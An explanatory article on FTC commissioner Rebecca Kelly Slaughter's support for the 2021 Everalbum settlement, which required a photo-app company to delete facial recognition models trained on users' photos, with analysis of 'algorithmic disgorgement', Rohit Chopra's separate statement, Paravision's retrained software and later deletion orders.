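# Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's position on the FTC's 2021 Everalbum facial recognition settlement

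## What did Everalbum do, and what did the FTC order?

In January 2021 Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then one of the five members of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), voted for a settlement with Everalbum, a San Francisco company that had used its customers' photos to develop facial recognition software. She did not issue a separate statement giving her own views on the case. Rohit Chopra was the only commissioner who did.

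The FTC is a consumer protection and competition agency. Its founding statute, U.S. Congress' *An Act To create a Federal Trade Commission*, provides for five commissioners, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The case against Everalbum rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (2025) calls a practice deceptive if a company's claims, omissions or conduct would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something material to the consumer's decisions.

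The FTC and Everalbum settled their case without a trial. When the FTC has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint, and the company can fight the charges before an administrative judge or settle. A company that settles does not have to admit liability, but it accepts a consent order that binds it like any other FTC order and gives up its right to challenge that order in court. The FTC then takes public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final.

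Facial recognition software of this kind uses a trained model to convert an image of a face into a string of numbers called a face embedding. Two pictures of the same person produce similar embeddings and pictures of different people do not, so the software can match faces by comparing embeddings. Training a good model takes many pictures of many people, with some indication of who is who. A photo app gets these when its users label their relatives. Photos, embeddings and models are separate, so a company can delete the photos and still keep a model trained on them.

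### The app and its "Friends" feature

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Everalbum had offered its app, Ever, since 2015, and about 12 million people worldwide had installed it. Users uploaded photos and videos from their phones, computers and social media accounts to the company's servers, which freed up space on their devices. In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature, "Friends", that grouped each user's photos by the faces in them and let the user tag a face with a name such as "Jane" or "Mom". The company turned on facial recognition for everyone who used the mobile app and gave them no way to turn it off.

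In May 2018, Everalbum showed users in Texas, Illinois, Washington state and the European Union a pop-up message explaining that Ever used facial recognition to create albums "of you and your friends" and asking whether they wanted this. The feature stayed off for them until they clicked "Yes", and a new setting let them change their minds later. Singer and Goodyear (2021), in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*, a law firm's note on the case, trace the choice these users were given to state biometric laws and the EU's data protection regulation. Users everywhere else got the same pop-up and setting in April 2019.

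Everalbum's legal trouble began in July 2018, when it posted a help article titled "What is Face Recognition?" The company wrote that when the feature is turned on, "you are letting us know that it's ok" to use the face embeddings of the people in your photos. This was accurate for users in Texas but not for users in Ohio, because their feature had been on from the start and the app gave them no way to turn it off.

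About 25% of the roughly 300,000 users who answered the pop-up, or some 75,000 people, turned facial recognition off. The FTC cited the 25% figure in a blog post for businesses as a sign that consumers care about facial recognition, and that statements about it may therefore be material, as deception law requires. The figure is a poor guide to what all of Ever's users wanted, since only one user answered for every 40 installations.

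### How the practice came to light

Users could not have learned from any of this that their photos were helping to build a product for other companies. Solon and Farivar (2019) reported it for NBC News on 9 May 2019, in *Ever, the photo storage app, has a side business*. Everalbum's chief executive, Doug Aley, told them that the company had turned to facial recognition about two and a half years earlier, after its leaders concluded that a free photo app "wasn't going to be a venture-scale business". Under the name Ever AI (later Paravision), the company sold the technology to businesses and advertised it to police forces and armies, though it had not signed up any police or military customers at the time. It promoted its private dataset of 13 billion photos and videos, which Aley confirmed came from users of the app.

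Before NBC's reporters contacted Everalbum, the only hint in its privacy policy was a line saying that users' files might help to "improve and train our products and these technologies". On 15 April, a week after they first made contact, Everalbum added a sentence that mentioned its facial recognition products for business customers. Aley denied that NBC's questions had prompted the change and said the old policy had been clear. Most of the seven users whom Solon and Farivar interviewed had not known their photos were being used this way. Aley also told the reporters that users had always been able to keep the app and refuse to have their photos train models. That seems to conflict with the FTC's later account, at least if he meant a setting in the app, because according to the FTC most users had no such setting until April 2019.

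### The four training datasets

Everalbum at first ran "Friends" on publicly available facial recognition technology but soon began to develop its own. The FTC alleged that between September 2017 and August 2019 the company built four training datasets, each combining faces from public collections with faces extracted from Ever users' photos. The users' faces numbered in the millions. Scripts selected images that were sharp enough, large enough and not duplicates, and that showed a tagged person with a minimum number of other pictures. The scripts excluded images from deactivated accounts and, for three of the four datasets, faces that the company's software classified as those of children under thirteen.

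The first dataset, from autumn 2017, had no other exclusions; the FTC described none based on where users lived or what they had agreed to. Everalbum tested the resulting technology and discarded it.

For the second, in April 2018, the company left out anyone whose IP address suggested they lived in the United States or the European Union. It tested and discarded that technology too.

The third dataset followed two months later, in June 2018, and included most American users again. Everalbum now excluded only users who appeared to live in Illinois, Texas, Washington or the European Union, the same places where it had just begun to ask permission for "Friends". It submitted the resulting technology to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests and compares the accuracy of facial recognition products.

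In August 2019, for the fourth dataset, Everalbum began excluding faces based on users' choices instead of their location. It left out the faces of any users who had not clicked "Yes" on the pop-up or turned on the setting. This was the commercially important dataset, because the company used the resulting technology in the Ever app and to build the services that Paravision sold to other businesses for purposes such as security, access control and payments. The FTC acknowledged that the company did not give those customers any of the users' photos or personal information.

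The one model that the FTC tied to paying customers therefore came from the users who had most plausibly agreed. Even their agreement was weak, because the pop-up asked about albums of friends, and a user who clicked "Yes" would have had to read the privacy policy to learn about the other use. The chronology is also incomplete. Ever AI already had business customers by May 2019, three months before the fourth dataset existed, and the FTC did not specify in the complaint what technology those customers were using.

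### The two counts

The FTC brought two counts against Everalbum, both for deception. It did not allege that training models on users' photos was unlawful in itself.

In Count I, the FTC charged that Everalbum had represented in the help article that it was not using facial recognition unless the user had enabled it. In fact, until April 2019, Everalbum used the technology by default on the photos of all mobile users outside the three states and the European Union, and gave them no setting to turn it off. Because the count depends on the article, it covers only the period from July 2018, when the article appeared, and not the previous seventeen months, when facial recognition also ran by default.

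Count II concerns deletion. About 36,000 users had deactivated their accounts since January 2017. Everalbum warned them that they would "permanently lose access" to their photos and albums, then showed a second message with a "DELETE" button. In multiple instances, it told customers who asked that deactivation would permanently delete everything on the account, and it made a similar but more hedged promise in its privacy policy. The FTC alleged that until at least October 2019, the company had not deleted any of these users' photos or videos and had stored them indefinitely. That month, it began deleting the contents of accounts that had been deactivated for more than three months.

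Everalbum neither admitted nor denied these allegations in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, except for the facts that gave the agency jurisdiction. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### The terms of the order

The first part of the order bars Everalbum from misrepresenting how it collects, uses, discloses, keeps or deletes personal information, how much control consumers have over these practices, or what it retains after someone closes an account. The ban applies to every product and service the company offers, so it covers much more than the help article and the deactivation messages.

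The second part of the order requires Everalbum to obtain a consumer's express consent before using their biometric information to create a face embedding, or to train or alter a facial recognition model. The company must first tell the consumer every purpose it intends, and must do so separately from its privacy policy and terms of use, which rules out the kind of disclosure it relied on in 2019. Only the app's user has to consent, not the friends and children in the user's pictures. The rule also doesn't apply to products that the company offers only outside the United States. David Valentine, a member of the public from Florida, objected that this was unfair to foreigners. The FTC (2021) replied that other countries' privacy laws would apply to such products and that Section 5 would continue to bind the company.

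The third part made the case notable. It imposed three duties to delete:

- within 30 days, all photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, all face embeddings derived from users who had not, by then, expressly consented to their creation;
- within 90 days, all "Affected Work Product", the order's term for any model or algorithm that Everalbum had developed in whole or in part with biometric information from Ever users.

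The third duty has no exception for consent. Everalbum could keep the embeddings of a user who answered "Yes," but it had to delete the models regardless, even the technology from August 2019. It could also keep the photos of people who had never asked to deactivate their accounts, though it had to comply with the consent rule before training a new model on them.

Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming each deletion. It could keep material that a government agency had requested or that the law required it to preserve, for instance as evidence in a lawsuit, but it had to describe what it was keeping and why, and delete it within 30 days after the obligation ended. A year after the order, it also had to submit a sworn compliance report detailing how it was meeting each term. The order runs for 20 years. It required no payment, but a company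 that violates a final FTC order faces a civil penalty, which the agency put at up to $43,280 per violation when it announced the settlement.

Everalbum had already shut down the app on 30 September 2020, according to Paravision's later sworn account. The consent rule therefore had no live consumer product to govern, and the order's immediate effect came mostly from the deletion requirements.

### The two votes

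The commissioners voted 5-0 in January 2021 to issue the proposed complaint and accept the agreement. They were Chairman Joseph Simons, Slaughter, Chopra, Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine Wilson. *Everalbum, Inc*, a summary by Harvard law students in JOLT Digest, described the case as the FTC's first to focus mainly on the misuse of facial recognition. A Federal Register notice (2021) opened the comment period, which ran until 24 February.

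The commission received two comments on the settlement but did not change it. In May 2021 it voted 4-0 to make the settlement final, according to the FTC's announcement. Simons had left by then, and Slaughter, who was acting chair, was one of the four. One commenter, the World Privacy Forum, had asked the agency to publish Everalbum's compliance report without waiting for freedom of information requests. The FTC (2021) agreed, citing the public interest in the deletions. In the report, which Aley signed on 5 May 2022, Paravision stated that it had submitted all three sworn confirmations on time.

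## What did Slaughter say about the settlement, and who wrote the separate statement?

Rohit Chopra alone wrote the separate statement. It is dated 8 January 2021 and carries the heading of his office, and the FTC named no other commissioner as having issued one when it announced the 5-0 vote. Slaughter gave her views on Everalbum in a speech that February, a law journal article that August and an interview the same year.

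The two commissioners are easy to confuse here. Both had dissented from the FTC's settlements with Facebook and YouTube in 2019, and both praised the same part of the Everalbum order. They also published a joint statement five days after the date on Chopra's statement, but it was about Flo, a period-tracking app that the FTC had accused of sharing users' health data with Facebook, Google and others.

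### Chopra's statement

In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2021) called today's facial recognition "fundamentally flawed", wrote that it reinforces harmful biases, and supported efforts to impose moratoria on it or otherwise severely restrict its use. Until such limits were in place, he wanted the FTC to use existing law to "deprive wrongdoers of technologies they build through unlawful collection" of Americans' faces.

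He therefore welcomed the deletion of the models, which made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In earlier cases, commissioners had voted to let companies that broke data protection law keep algorithms that got much of their value from the data. Chopra called the change "an important course correction" and cited two 2019 settlements that the FTC had approved 3-2. Google and YouTube paid a civil penalty over data they had illegally collected from children, but they kept the algorithms that the data had improved and, by Chopra's analysis, still made a profit. Facebook's settlement covered facial recognition practices that violated a 2012 FTC order, but the company did not have to give up any facial recognition technology.

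That description of those two cases is fair, but the Everalbum remedy was not entirely new. In December 2019 the FTC had ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that gathered information through a Facebook app, to destroy its data and algorithms. *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the 2021 Digiday article that contains Slaughter's interview, quotes the order as covering "any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from the data. Slaughter told Digiday that this had been "an important part of the outcome for me in that case" and that it laid the groundwork for creative remedies in other digital markets. She saw Everalbum as building on the Cambridge Analytica order, while Chopra saw it as a break with other FTC actions from 2019.

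Chopra also described the deletion requirement a little too narrowly. He wrote that Everalbum had to delete technologies enhanced by "improperly obtained photos", but the order covers any model developed with Ever users' biometric information, including that of users who had consented.

He called it "unfortunate" that the settlement did not require Everalbum to pay any penalty. He attributed this to the commissioners themselves, who had approved scores of settlements over deceptive data practices but had never turned them into a rule that would let the FTC seek penalties for a first offence.

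Chopra also used the case to argue for state privacy laws. Everalbum had taken more care with people in Illinois, Texas and Washington, which have laws on biometric data, so the Americans it deceived were in states without such laws. He urged Congress to resist lobbying for a federal law that would wipe out the states' protections. He ended by asking the FTC, the states and foreign regulators to bring more cases against facial recognition companies that discriminate or make false claims about accuracy.

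### Slaughter's speech of February 2021

Slaughter voted for the settlement without comment. She did write about other privacy cases that month, including the joint statement on Flo and a 19 January dissent from the final approval of a settlement with Zoom. Her silence on Everalbum therefore probably meant that she had no serious objection, though it doesn't prove that.

Slaughter removed most of the doubt three weeks later, in a speech to the Future of Privacy Forum on 10 February 2021 (*Acting FTC Chair Slaughter Speaks on Protecting Privacy and Data Security*). Having just begun to lead the FTC, she asked whether it was doing everything it could to deter violations, both by the company it had caught and by others in the market, and whether it was doing enough for the consumers a company had wronged. She wanted more relief in the form of "meaningful disgorgement" and "effective consumer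 notice".

In law, disgorgement means making a wrongdoer give up what it gained. Slaughter used Everalbum as her example, telling the audience that the FTC had "achieved an innovative disgorgement remedy" by requiring the company to delete models and algorithms developed with users' photos or videos. She wanted the agency to apply the principle to other companies that collect or use data unlawfully.

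Slaughter's example of notice was Flo, which had to tell its users about its false promises. She argued that notice lets people leave a service or stop recommending it, and that it "accords consumers the dignity of knowing what happened". Many consumers will never hear of an FTC case unless the company tells them. She planned to push staff to include notice in privacy orders routinely.

The settlement she had just praised seems to fall short on this second point, though she did not mention this in the speech. The FTC's announcement does not list any requirement that Everalbum tell Ever's users it had misled them. By Slaughter's own reasoning, many of the people whose faces helped train the models probably never found out.

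She also wanted the FTC to charge companies with every violation the facts supported, and noted that she had argued for adding unfairness counts in other cases. Everalbum faced only deception counts. In an article later that year, she wrote that secretly collecting "audio or visual data" to feed an algorithm could be unfair under Section 5. That is close to what Everalbum did, but she did not draw the connection or criticise the complaint.

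### The argument for algorithmic disgorgement

In *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, published in August, Slaughter, Kopec and Batal (2021) called the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement". A law firm, quoted by Digiday, had already used the term in its assessment of Slaughter's February speech. Janice Kopec and Mohamad Batal worked in Slaughter's office and contributed to the article, which is written in her voice. It is mostly about how algorithms can harm people in employment, credit, health care and housing, and only one paragraph covers Everalbum. That paragraph ends with "Not worth it", the message that the remedy should send to companies that collect data illicitly to train AI models.

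Neither the speech nor the article spells out the argument in full. Put together, they give something like this:

1. When a company deceives people into paying for a product, the FTC routinely makes it give up the money.
2. It does so because a company should not profit from breaking the law.
3. When a company collects or uses people's data unlawfully, its gain includes the data and whatever it builds from the data. In Everalbum's case, that meant facial recognition models.
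4. The company should therefore give up the models as well as the data.

The third step matters most. Everalbum's Ever app was free, so there was no obvious purchase price to take back. Deleting only the photos would not have been enough, because the company would still have had the models.

A company that expects to lose its model also has less reason to train one on data it shouldn't have. Slaughter told Digiday that she wanted remedies that address "the incentives that companies face" and not only "the surface-level practice that's problematic". The article refers readers to her Facebook dissent for her views on deterrence, so she evidently saw the deletion of Everalbum's models as an answer to a problem she had been writing about since 2019.

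The comparison with money is imperfect, though. Surrendered money can go to the people who lost it, but Ever's users got no compensation from the deletion of the models. It is also hard to take only the unlawful part of the gain. Everalbum had trained its models on a mixture of public images and users' photos, and its engineers' work no doubt contributed too. Separating the contribution of one group of faces from a trained model is much harder than separating lawful from unlawful revenue, and the order did not attempt it. Slaughter could reasonably answer that a company that mixes lawful and unlawful sources is responsible for that difficulty, but neither the speech nor the article addresses the objection.

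Her principle also does not fully match the order. It covers models built from data that a company obtained or used unlawfully. The model behind Everalbum's commercial services was trained on photos from users who had clicked "Yes", and the FTC did not allege that this training was unlawful in itself. Unless those users' consent was inadequate, deleting the model needs a justification other than taking back an unlawful gain.

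### The legal basis

The article supplies one, though it does not discuss this problem. Slaughter and colleagues write that the authority for algorithmic disgorgement comes from the FTC's power to order relief that is "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". In a footnote, they cite two court decisions on fencing-in relief, which means order terms broader than the violation, meant to prevent similar conduct.

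In the older decision, *FTC v. Ruberoid Co.* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the FTC does not have to confine an order to the "narrow lane" of a company's past violations and may "close all roads to the prohibited goal". In *Telebrands Corp. v. FTC* (2006), a federal appeals court accepted that an order's provisions can be "broader than the conduct that is declared unlawful". However, under the Supreme Court's 1965 decision in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.*, fencing-in relief must have a "reasonable relation to the unlawful practices found to exist". Slaughter had cited this limit in her YouTube dissent two years earlier.

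On this basis, the FTC would have to show that deleting the whole model was reasonably related to the deception, not that every face in the training set was there unlawfully. Deletion is easier to defend for Everalbum, which allegedly misled users about facial recognition while developing it, than for a company whose false claims had nothing to do with its models.

Still, the authorities that the article cites do not quite support its argument. Disgorgement takes away what a company gained from past conduct, while the cited passages on fencing-in relief concern how much future conduct an order can forbid. They do not establish that the FTC can make a company destroy a valuable product because the company profited from making it. The deterrence argument partly addresses this problem, since losing a model might discourage a company from repeating the conduct. But Everalbum agreed to the order,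 so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed it on a company that refused.

### Where the two commissioners differed

Chopra and Slaughter agreed on the main point, that a company should lose technology it built through unlawful data practices, and both wanted the FTC to require this again. They also shared a concern about racial bias. In her speech, Slaughter described "clear and disturbing evidence" that facial recognition is less accurate for people who are not white, and pointed out that faulty matches had led to the wrongful arrest of Black men at least three times.

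She did not go as far as Chopra, who supported moratoria specifically on facial recognition. In the speech, she promised to "redouble" the FTC's efforts to find violations of the law. Her article said a moratorium "might be appropriate and necessary" for certain uses of AI that pose a profound risk of injustice, but did not specify which ones.

In her article, Slaughter praised Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, partly because it lets individuals sue when public enforcers lack the resources, but unlike Chopra, she did not connect it to Everalbum. The article dates the act to 2008, which complicates Chopra's argument, because Everalbum turned on facial recognition for all its mobile users in February 2017 and did not start asking people in Illinois for permission until May 2018. State law may well explain why the company treated them better after that, but it does not seem to have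 protected them during the first fifteen months.

Both commissioners wanted the FTC to write rules on data practices. Chopra wanted them because they would make penalties possible, while Slaughter mainly argued that they would tell companies where the legal limits are before anyone is harmed. Only Chopra objected that Everalbum had paid no penalty.

### What her earlier dissents show

In the February speech, Slaughter listed Facebook, YouTube and Zoom among the privacy settlements from which she had dissented, usually because she thought the FTC should have obtained stronger relief for consumers. She was willing to go to court if a company would not agree to enough relief in negotiations.

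Facebook had agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion, the largest fine any company had faced for violating consumers' privacy. Slaughter warned that the fine and the accompanying order would not restrict how Facebook collected or used people's data, MIT Technology Review reported. President Trump fired her from the FTC in March 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 in June 2026 that the firing was lawful, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In her first public speech as a former commissioner, *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Slaughter gave a similar reason for the Facebook dissent, saying that she and Chopra did not believe the settlement would deter the company from breaking the law.

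Her YouTube dissent of September 2019 is more specific about the relief she wanted. The settlement required uploaders to state whether each video was for children, and YouTube would then stop showing targeted advertising on the children's videos. Slaughter (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, acknowledged that the civil penalty was the largest ever under the children's privacy law, but expected the changes to the platform to have a more lasting effect. She objected that YouTube did not have to check whether uploaders were telling the truth, and expected "significant deceit" because targeted advertising paid both uploaders and YouTube more. She compared the order to a fence "with only three sides" and wanted a technical system that would find mislabelled videos and turn off targeted advertising on them.

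She generally agreed with Chopra on the size of the penalty and left the details to him. But a record payment was not enough to win her vote when she thought the company would still have reason to break the law. Everalbum, by contrast, paid nothing but had to delete the technology.

The YouTube dissent also suggests that Slaughter's support for algorithm deletion grew over time. In 2021 Chopra criticised the YouTube settlement for letting the company keep algorithms improved with children's data. Slaughter did not ask for their deletion in her 2019 dissent. She wanted YouTube to use its technology, and pointed out that it already had software that sorted videos by age group. The Cambridge Analytica order came three months after her dissent.

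### Did she object that Everalbum paid nothing?

Slaughter did not complain about the lack of a monetary penalty for Everalbum in her speech, her article or her remarks to Digiday. She did mention in the speech that the FTC had no civil penalty authority under most of the statutes it enforced, but she was describing the agency's general position before turning to Everalbum. Her argument for the remedy may explain why she did not raise the point. If the model is what the company gained, deleting it does roughly what taking the money does in an ordinary deception case. But this is an inference, and she could have regretted the lack of a penalty without mentioning it.

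The closest thing to a complaint from Slaughter's time as acting chair is an FTC letter to the World Privacy Forum, one of the two commenters on the settlement. World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* dates the letter 6 May 2021. The FTC wrote that it "continues to urge Congress" to pass privacy legislation allowing civil penalties for first-time offences. The letter states the commission's position, which Slaughter may have shared, but it is not a personal statement by her and does not call the Everalbum settlement inadequate.

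## Did deleting the models take away what Everalbum had gained?

Slaughter's premise was that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" developed with it (quoted in Mintz 2024, a law firm's account of the remedy). On that premise, deletion could take the place of a payment only if Everalbum had obtained its models through the conduct the FTC charged and lost something of value by deleting them, and both conditions are doubtful.

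### The charges and the models

Neither count charged Everalbum with training models on its users' photos. The first count concerned a help article that was misleading from July 2018 to April 2019, and Everalbum compiled all four datasets outside those months. It compiled the third in June 2018, just before the article appeared, and the fourth in August 2019, four months after users everywhere got a choice. The second count, about photos the company kept after people closed their accounts, is even less connected to the training, because the scripts that picked out faces skipped deactivated accounts.

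Some photos could have reached the August 2019 dataset partly because of the article's false statement. Someone in Ohio, for example, might have read the article in late 2018, believed it, kept uploading photos and then clicked "Yes" the following spring. But the FTC did not make this argument in its complaint, and it would cover only some of the faces.

Accounts of the case tend to overlook when Everalbum compiled its training images. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025), a law article critical of the remedy, describes Everalbum as having obtained face embeddings and tags by deception and then lost the algorithms trained on them. That description is fair for embeddings the company made while its help article was misleading, but it compiled its training images before and after that period.

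The gap matters because disgorgement depends on tracing a gain back to a wrong. Lee compares it to the rule in American criminal trials that excludes evidence from an illegal search and anything that evidence led the police to find. Courts make an exception if the police would have found the evidence anyway, since the illegal search then gained them nothing. Everalbum's order, which covers any model built even partly with Ever users' biometric information, has no such exception.

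Deletion makes more sense as fencing-in relief, which concerns a company's future conduct and not how much it has gained. The order's consent rule applies only when Everalbum creates a face embedding or trains or alters a model, so if the company had kept its existing models, it could have gone on selling them for years without asking anyone's permission. That is a decent reason to order deletion, and it doesn't require the FTC to show that any particular face was in the training set unlawfully.

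Someone who prefers the disgorgement reading can reply that users who said "Yes" to photo albums did not agree to help train a commercial product for security and payments, and that the friends in their pictures were never asked. This is a good objection to what Everalbum did. But the FTC did not charge the company with deception for hiding the second use. It probably could have, and the remedy would then have fitted the charges.

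### The replacement

Paravision had a substitute ready before the FTC announced the settlement. It released the fourth generation of its software in September 2020, the month it closed the Ever app. The company said it had not trained this version on any Ever data and was deleting all the app's photos and videos. The order required less, letting the company keep the photos of people who had never asked to deactivate their accounts. On Paravision's internal tests, the new software made up to 36% fewer errors than the last version the company had submitted to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

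NIST runs a one-to-one test, in which software decides whether two pictures show the same person, and a one-to-many test, in which it searches a database for a match. The early ranks below come from the trade sites ID Tech Wire and Biometric Update (*Paravision joins podium for mugshot and webcam biometric accuracy*), and the later ones from the company's announcements.

| Results | Test | Ever data in training? | Paravision's rank worldwide |
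|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | One-to-one | Probably | 1st overall |
| March 2020 | One-to-many | Probably | Top 3 in several categories |
| February 2021 | One-to-many | No, according to Paravision | 4th on mugshot and webcam images, 6th on visa and border images |
| December 2024 | One-to-many | No, under its 2020 pledge | Top 5 on visa and border images |
| July 2025 | Both | No, under its 2020 pledge | Top 5 on visa and border images |

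The February 2021 results are the best check on the September announcement, because NIST tested the fourth-generation software. Paravision (2021) reported that its error rates had fallen by 25–30% since its previous submission, a large drop, though slightly smaller than its own tests had suggested. It remained the top vendor from the United States, Britain and the European Union. By July 2025, according to Paravision (2025), its error rates were 80% lower than in 2019 on the one-to-one test and 90% lower on the one-to-many test.

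Paravision can choose flattering categories for its announcements, but it would struggle to invent a rank because NIST publishes its results. Biometric Update's *Paravision's next generation algorithm cracks top 5 on NIST FRTE 1:N benchmark* names the four companies ahead of Paravision in December 2024, from Kazakhstan, China and Japan. The more serious limitation is that NIST measures accuracy and does not audit training data, so its tests cannot confirm that Ever photos played no part in the new models or show how much better the software might have been with them. Still, there is no sign that giving up the photos hurt Paravision's products.

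### What the chief executive swore to

In a May 2022 compliance report, Doug Aley swore that Paravision had not trained the technology it sold on any personal information collected through Ever. He said the company had used public datasets, pictures of employees who had agreed in writing, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area that were contractually required to get consent.

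Aley's report covers the deletion only in the sentence about timely confirmations. He did not list the models the company had destroyed or explain what it had done about backups. The order did not require an outside audit, although it lets the FTC demand more sworn reports, inspect records and interview staff. Aley's report mentions no such request. He could have been prosecuted for perjury if he lied, which is some reason to believe him, but the report gives the public no way to check.

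It also leaves open what happened to customers' copies. Paravision offered the fourth-generation software, like earlier releases, both as an online service and as a kit that customers could build into their products. The order required the company to delete its models but not to ask customers to delete their copies.

A company can also use an old model to build a new one, for example by having it sort and label the pictures in a public dataset. Aley's statement about training data could still be true of a model made that way. The order might well forbid this, because it defines "Affected Work Product" so broadly, but an outsider would have trouble detecting it. There is no evidence that Paravision did this.

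### What the company kept

Everalbum had business customers by May 2019 and later sold services built with the August 2019 dataset. The order did not take away the revenue or the customers, and the company's engineers still knew which training methods had worked.

Paravision has also kept its reputation, and in July 2025 it was still advertising that it had ranked first in the world in 2019. According to the FTC's complaint, the company had submitted to NIST the technology it developed with the June 2018 dataset, which included most American users at a time when they could not turn off facial recognition. The complaint does not identify the winning submission, but the August 2019 dataset almost certainly came too late for results published that month. Paravision therefore probably won its best-known ranking with the help of photos from people who had never had a choice. Paravision's *White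 Paper* on the March 2020 results says that its software's rate of missed matches had fallen by up to 95% in two years of NIST submissions, all made while it was using Ever photos. Other improvements surely contributed, so the figure doesn't measure how much the photos helped.

About a year after compiling its last Ever dataset, the company had replacement software that was more accurate and, by its account, used none of the Ever photos. This suggests that Everalbum had mostly gained a head start. It could delete a model in 2021, but by then it had already used the head start to find customers and build a reputation.

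### Too late, or early enough to matter?

The deadline for deleting the models was in early August 2021, about eleven months after the replacement came out. By then, losing the old models probably did Paravision very little harm.

The FTC's case may have hurt the company more before that. Paravision had to find new training data, and it gave up a collection of 13 billion photos and videos that it had once promoted to customers. Judging by the dates, the most likely reason was scrutiny. NBC News exposed the practice in May 2019, and late that year the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy its algorithms, so Everalbum's lawyers had good reason to expect a similar demand. But Paravision called the closure of the app voluntary, and Aley had already concluded that a free photo app would never be a big enough business, which would also have made the app easier to close.

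If scrutiny did lead the company to retrain, the prospect of deletion achieved more than the deletion itself. That would fit Slaughter's emphasis on incentives. Lawyers for other technology companies took notice. Digiday quoted Kate Berry of Davis Wright Tremaine, who expected the FTC to consider formal demands for information on these issues over the following months and years. Lawyers at another firm, Orrick, advised companies developing AI to consider properly informing people about how they process people's data.

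That shows the warning reached law firms, but not that their clients changed their practices. A client who looked closely at Everalbum might have found the case reassuring. The company used the photos, attracted customers, retrained its models under pressure and stayed near the top of the rankings. Outsiders don't know what the retraining cost, but it is far from obvious that a competitor would have concluded that collecting the data was "not worth it".

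### Objections to the remedy

Lee, a visiting law professor at George Washington University, argues that algorithmic disgorgement has become two remedies. The data-based remedy destroys a model because of how someone obtained the training data. The use-based remedy, which is more like a product recall, destroys a model because of the harm it does, even if its makers built it lawfully. Lee considers Amazon's scrapped hiring tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's", a good candidate for the use-based remedy.

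The Everalbum order addressed how the company got its training data, so it did nothing about the racial bias that worried both Chopra and Slaughter. A model trained on properly licensed pictures can still misidentify Black people.

Lee's main objection concerns what she calls the algorithmic supply chain. One company may collect data, a second train a model on it and a third build the model into a product. If the first breaks the law, deleting the model harms the second, which may have known nothing about the violation, and everyone whose products depend on the model, while the company that broke the law may lose nothing. Lee points to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used other companies' facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. In a settlement announced in December 2023, the FTC required it to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them. Rite Aid was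 not in the business of developing models, so in Lee's view it lost nothing from this part of the order.

The objection is weak in Everalbum's case because the company itself collected the photos, trained the models and sold them. It would apply much better to Paravision, which now buys images from suppliers.

A recent case shows both the objection and a reply to it. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in breach of OkCupid's own privacy policy. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai then certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai was the one that lost models, although the FTC had not accused it of anything.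 But its founder had asked OkCupid for the data. A developer that could lose a model has a reason to ask whether a supplier may share the photos, and Clarifai might have asked sooner if it had expected to lose one.

Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend makes a different criticism in *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend (2025)). According to Margot Kaminski's Jotwell review of both articles, he objects to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a small amount of unlawful data is enough to require deleting a whole model. He would ask how much of the model's value came from that data, how culpable the company was, and whether a milder remedy would be enough. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss alternatives including machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

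Everalbum is a mixed case under Wilf-Townsend's test. Millions of users' faces were more than a negligible part of a facial recognition dataset, but the FTC never alleged that using them for training was unlawful. Kaminski replies that any such test would bring back the problem of pricing data, which deletion lets regulators avoid. She also thinks both authors understate the remedy's value to an agency that lost an important way of obtaining money in a 2021 Supreme Court ruling. That loss explains the later orders better than Everalbum's, because the commissioners accepted the Everalbum settlement before the ruling.

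### The other deletion orders

Everalbum is a better test of Slaughter's theory than most of the other cases. Cambridge Analytica, for example, had shut down before the FTC filed its complaint in 2019, so the order could not hurt its business. The charge did fit the remedy in that case, because the company had allegedly collected the data through deception.

The fit was also close in 2022 for Kurbo, a weight-management service for children owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that it had collected children's data without properly notifying their parents or getting verifiable consent. Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* calls the order the first of its kind under the federal children's privacy law. But as Lee notes, the FTC did not allege that anyone had trained an algorithm on the data. Everalbum, by contrast,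 was a working company whose main product was the model.

The FTC used the remedy more often after that, against the education platform Edmodo and the camera maker Ring in 2023 and three more companies in 2024. The latest order in Lee's survey, against the software company Avast, dates from June 2024. The FTC also began to address copies held by others when it required Rite Aid to tell third parties that had received its images to delete them and any models derived from them.

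Under its current leadership, the agency has been more reluctant to order deletion. In December 2025 it proposed an order requiring Illuminate Education, a school software company, to delete unnecessary data, as the lawyer Holly Melton reported. But it required no deletion from Disney or OkCupid, according to Hughes and Whitford's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026). They quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deleting data and algorithms is among "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available.

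### Does Everalbum's order still stand?

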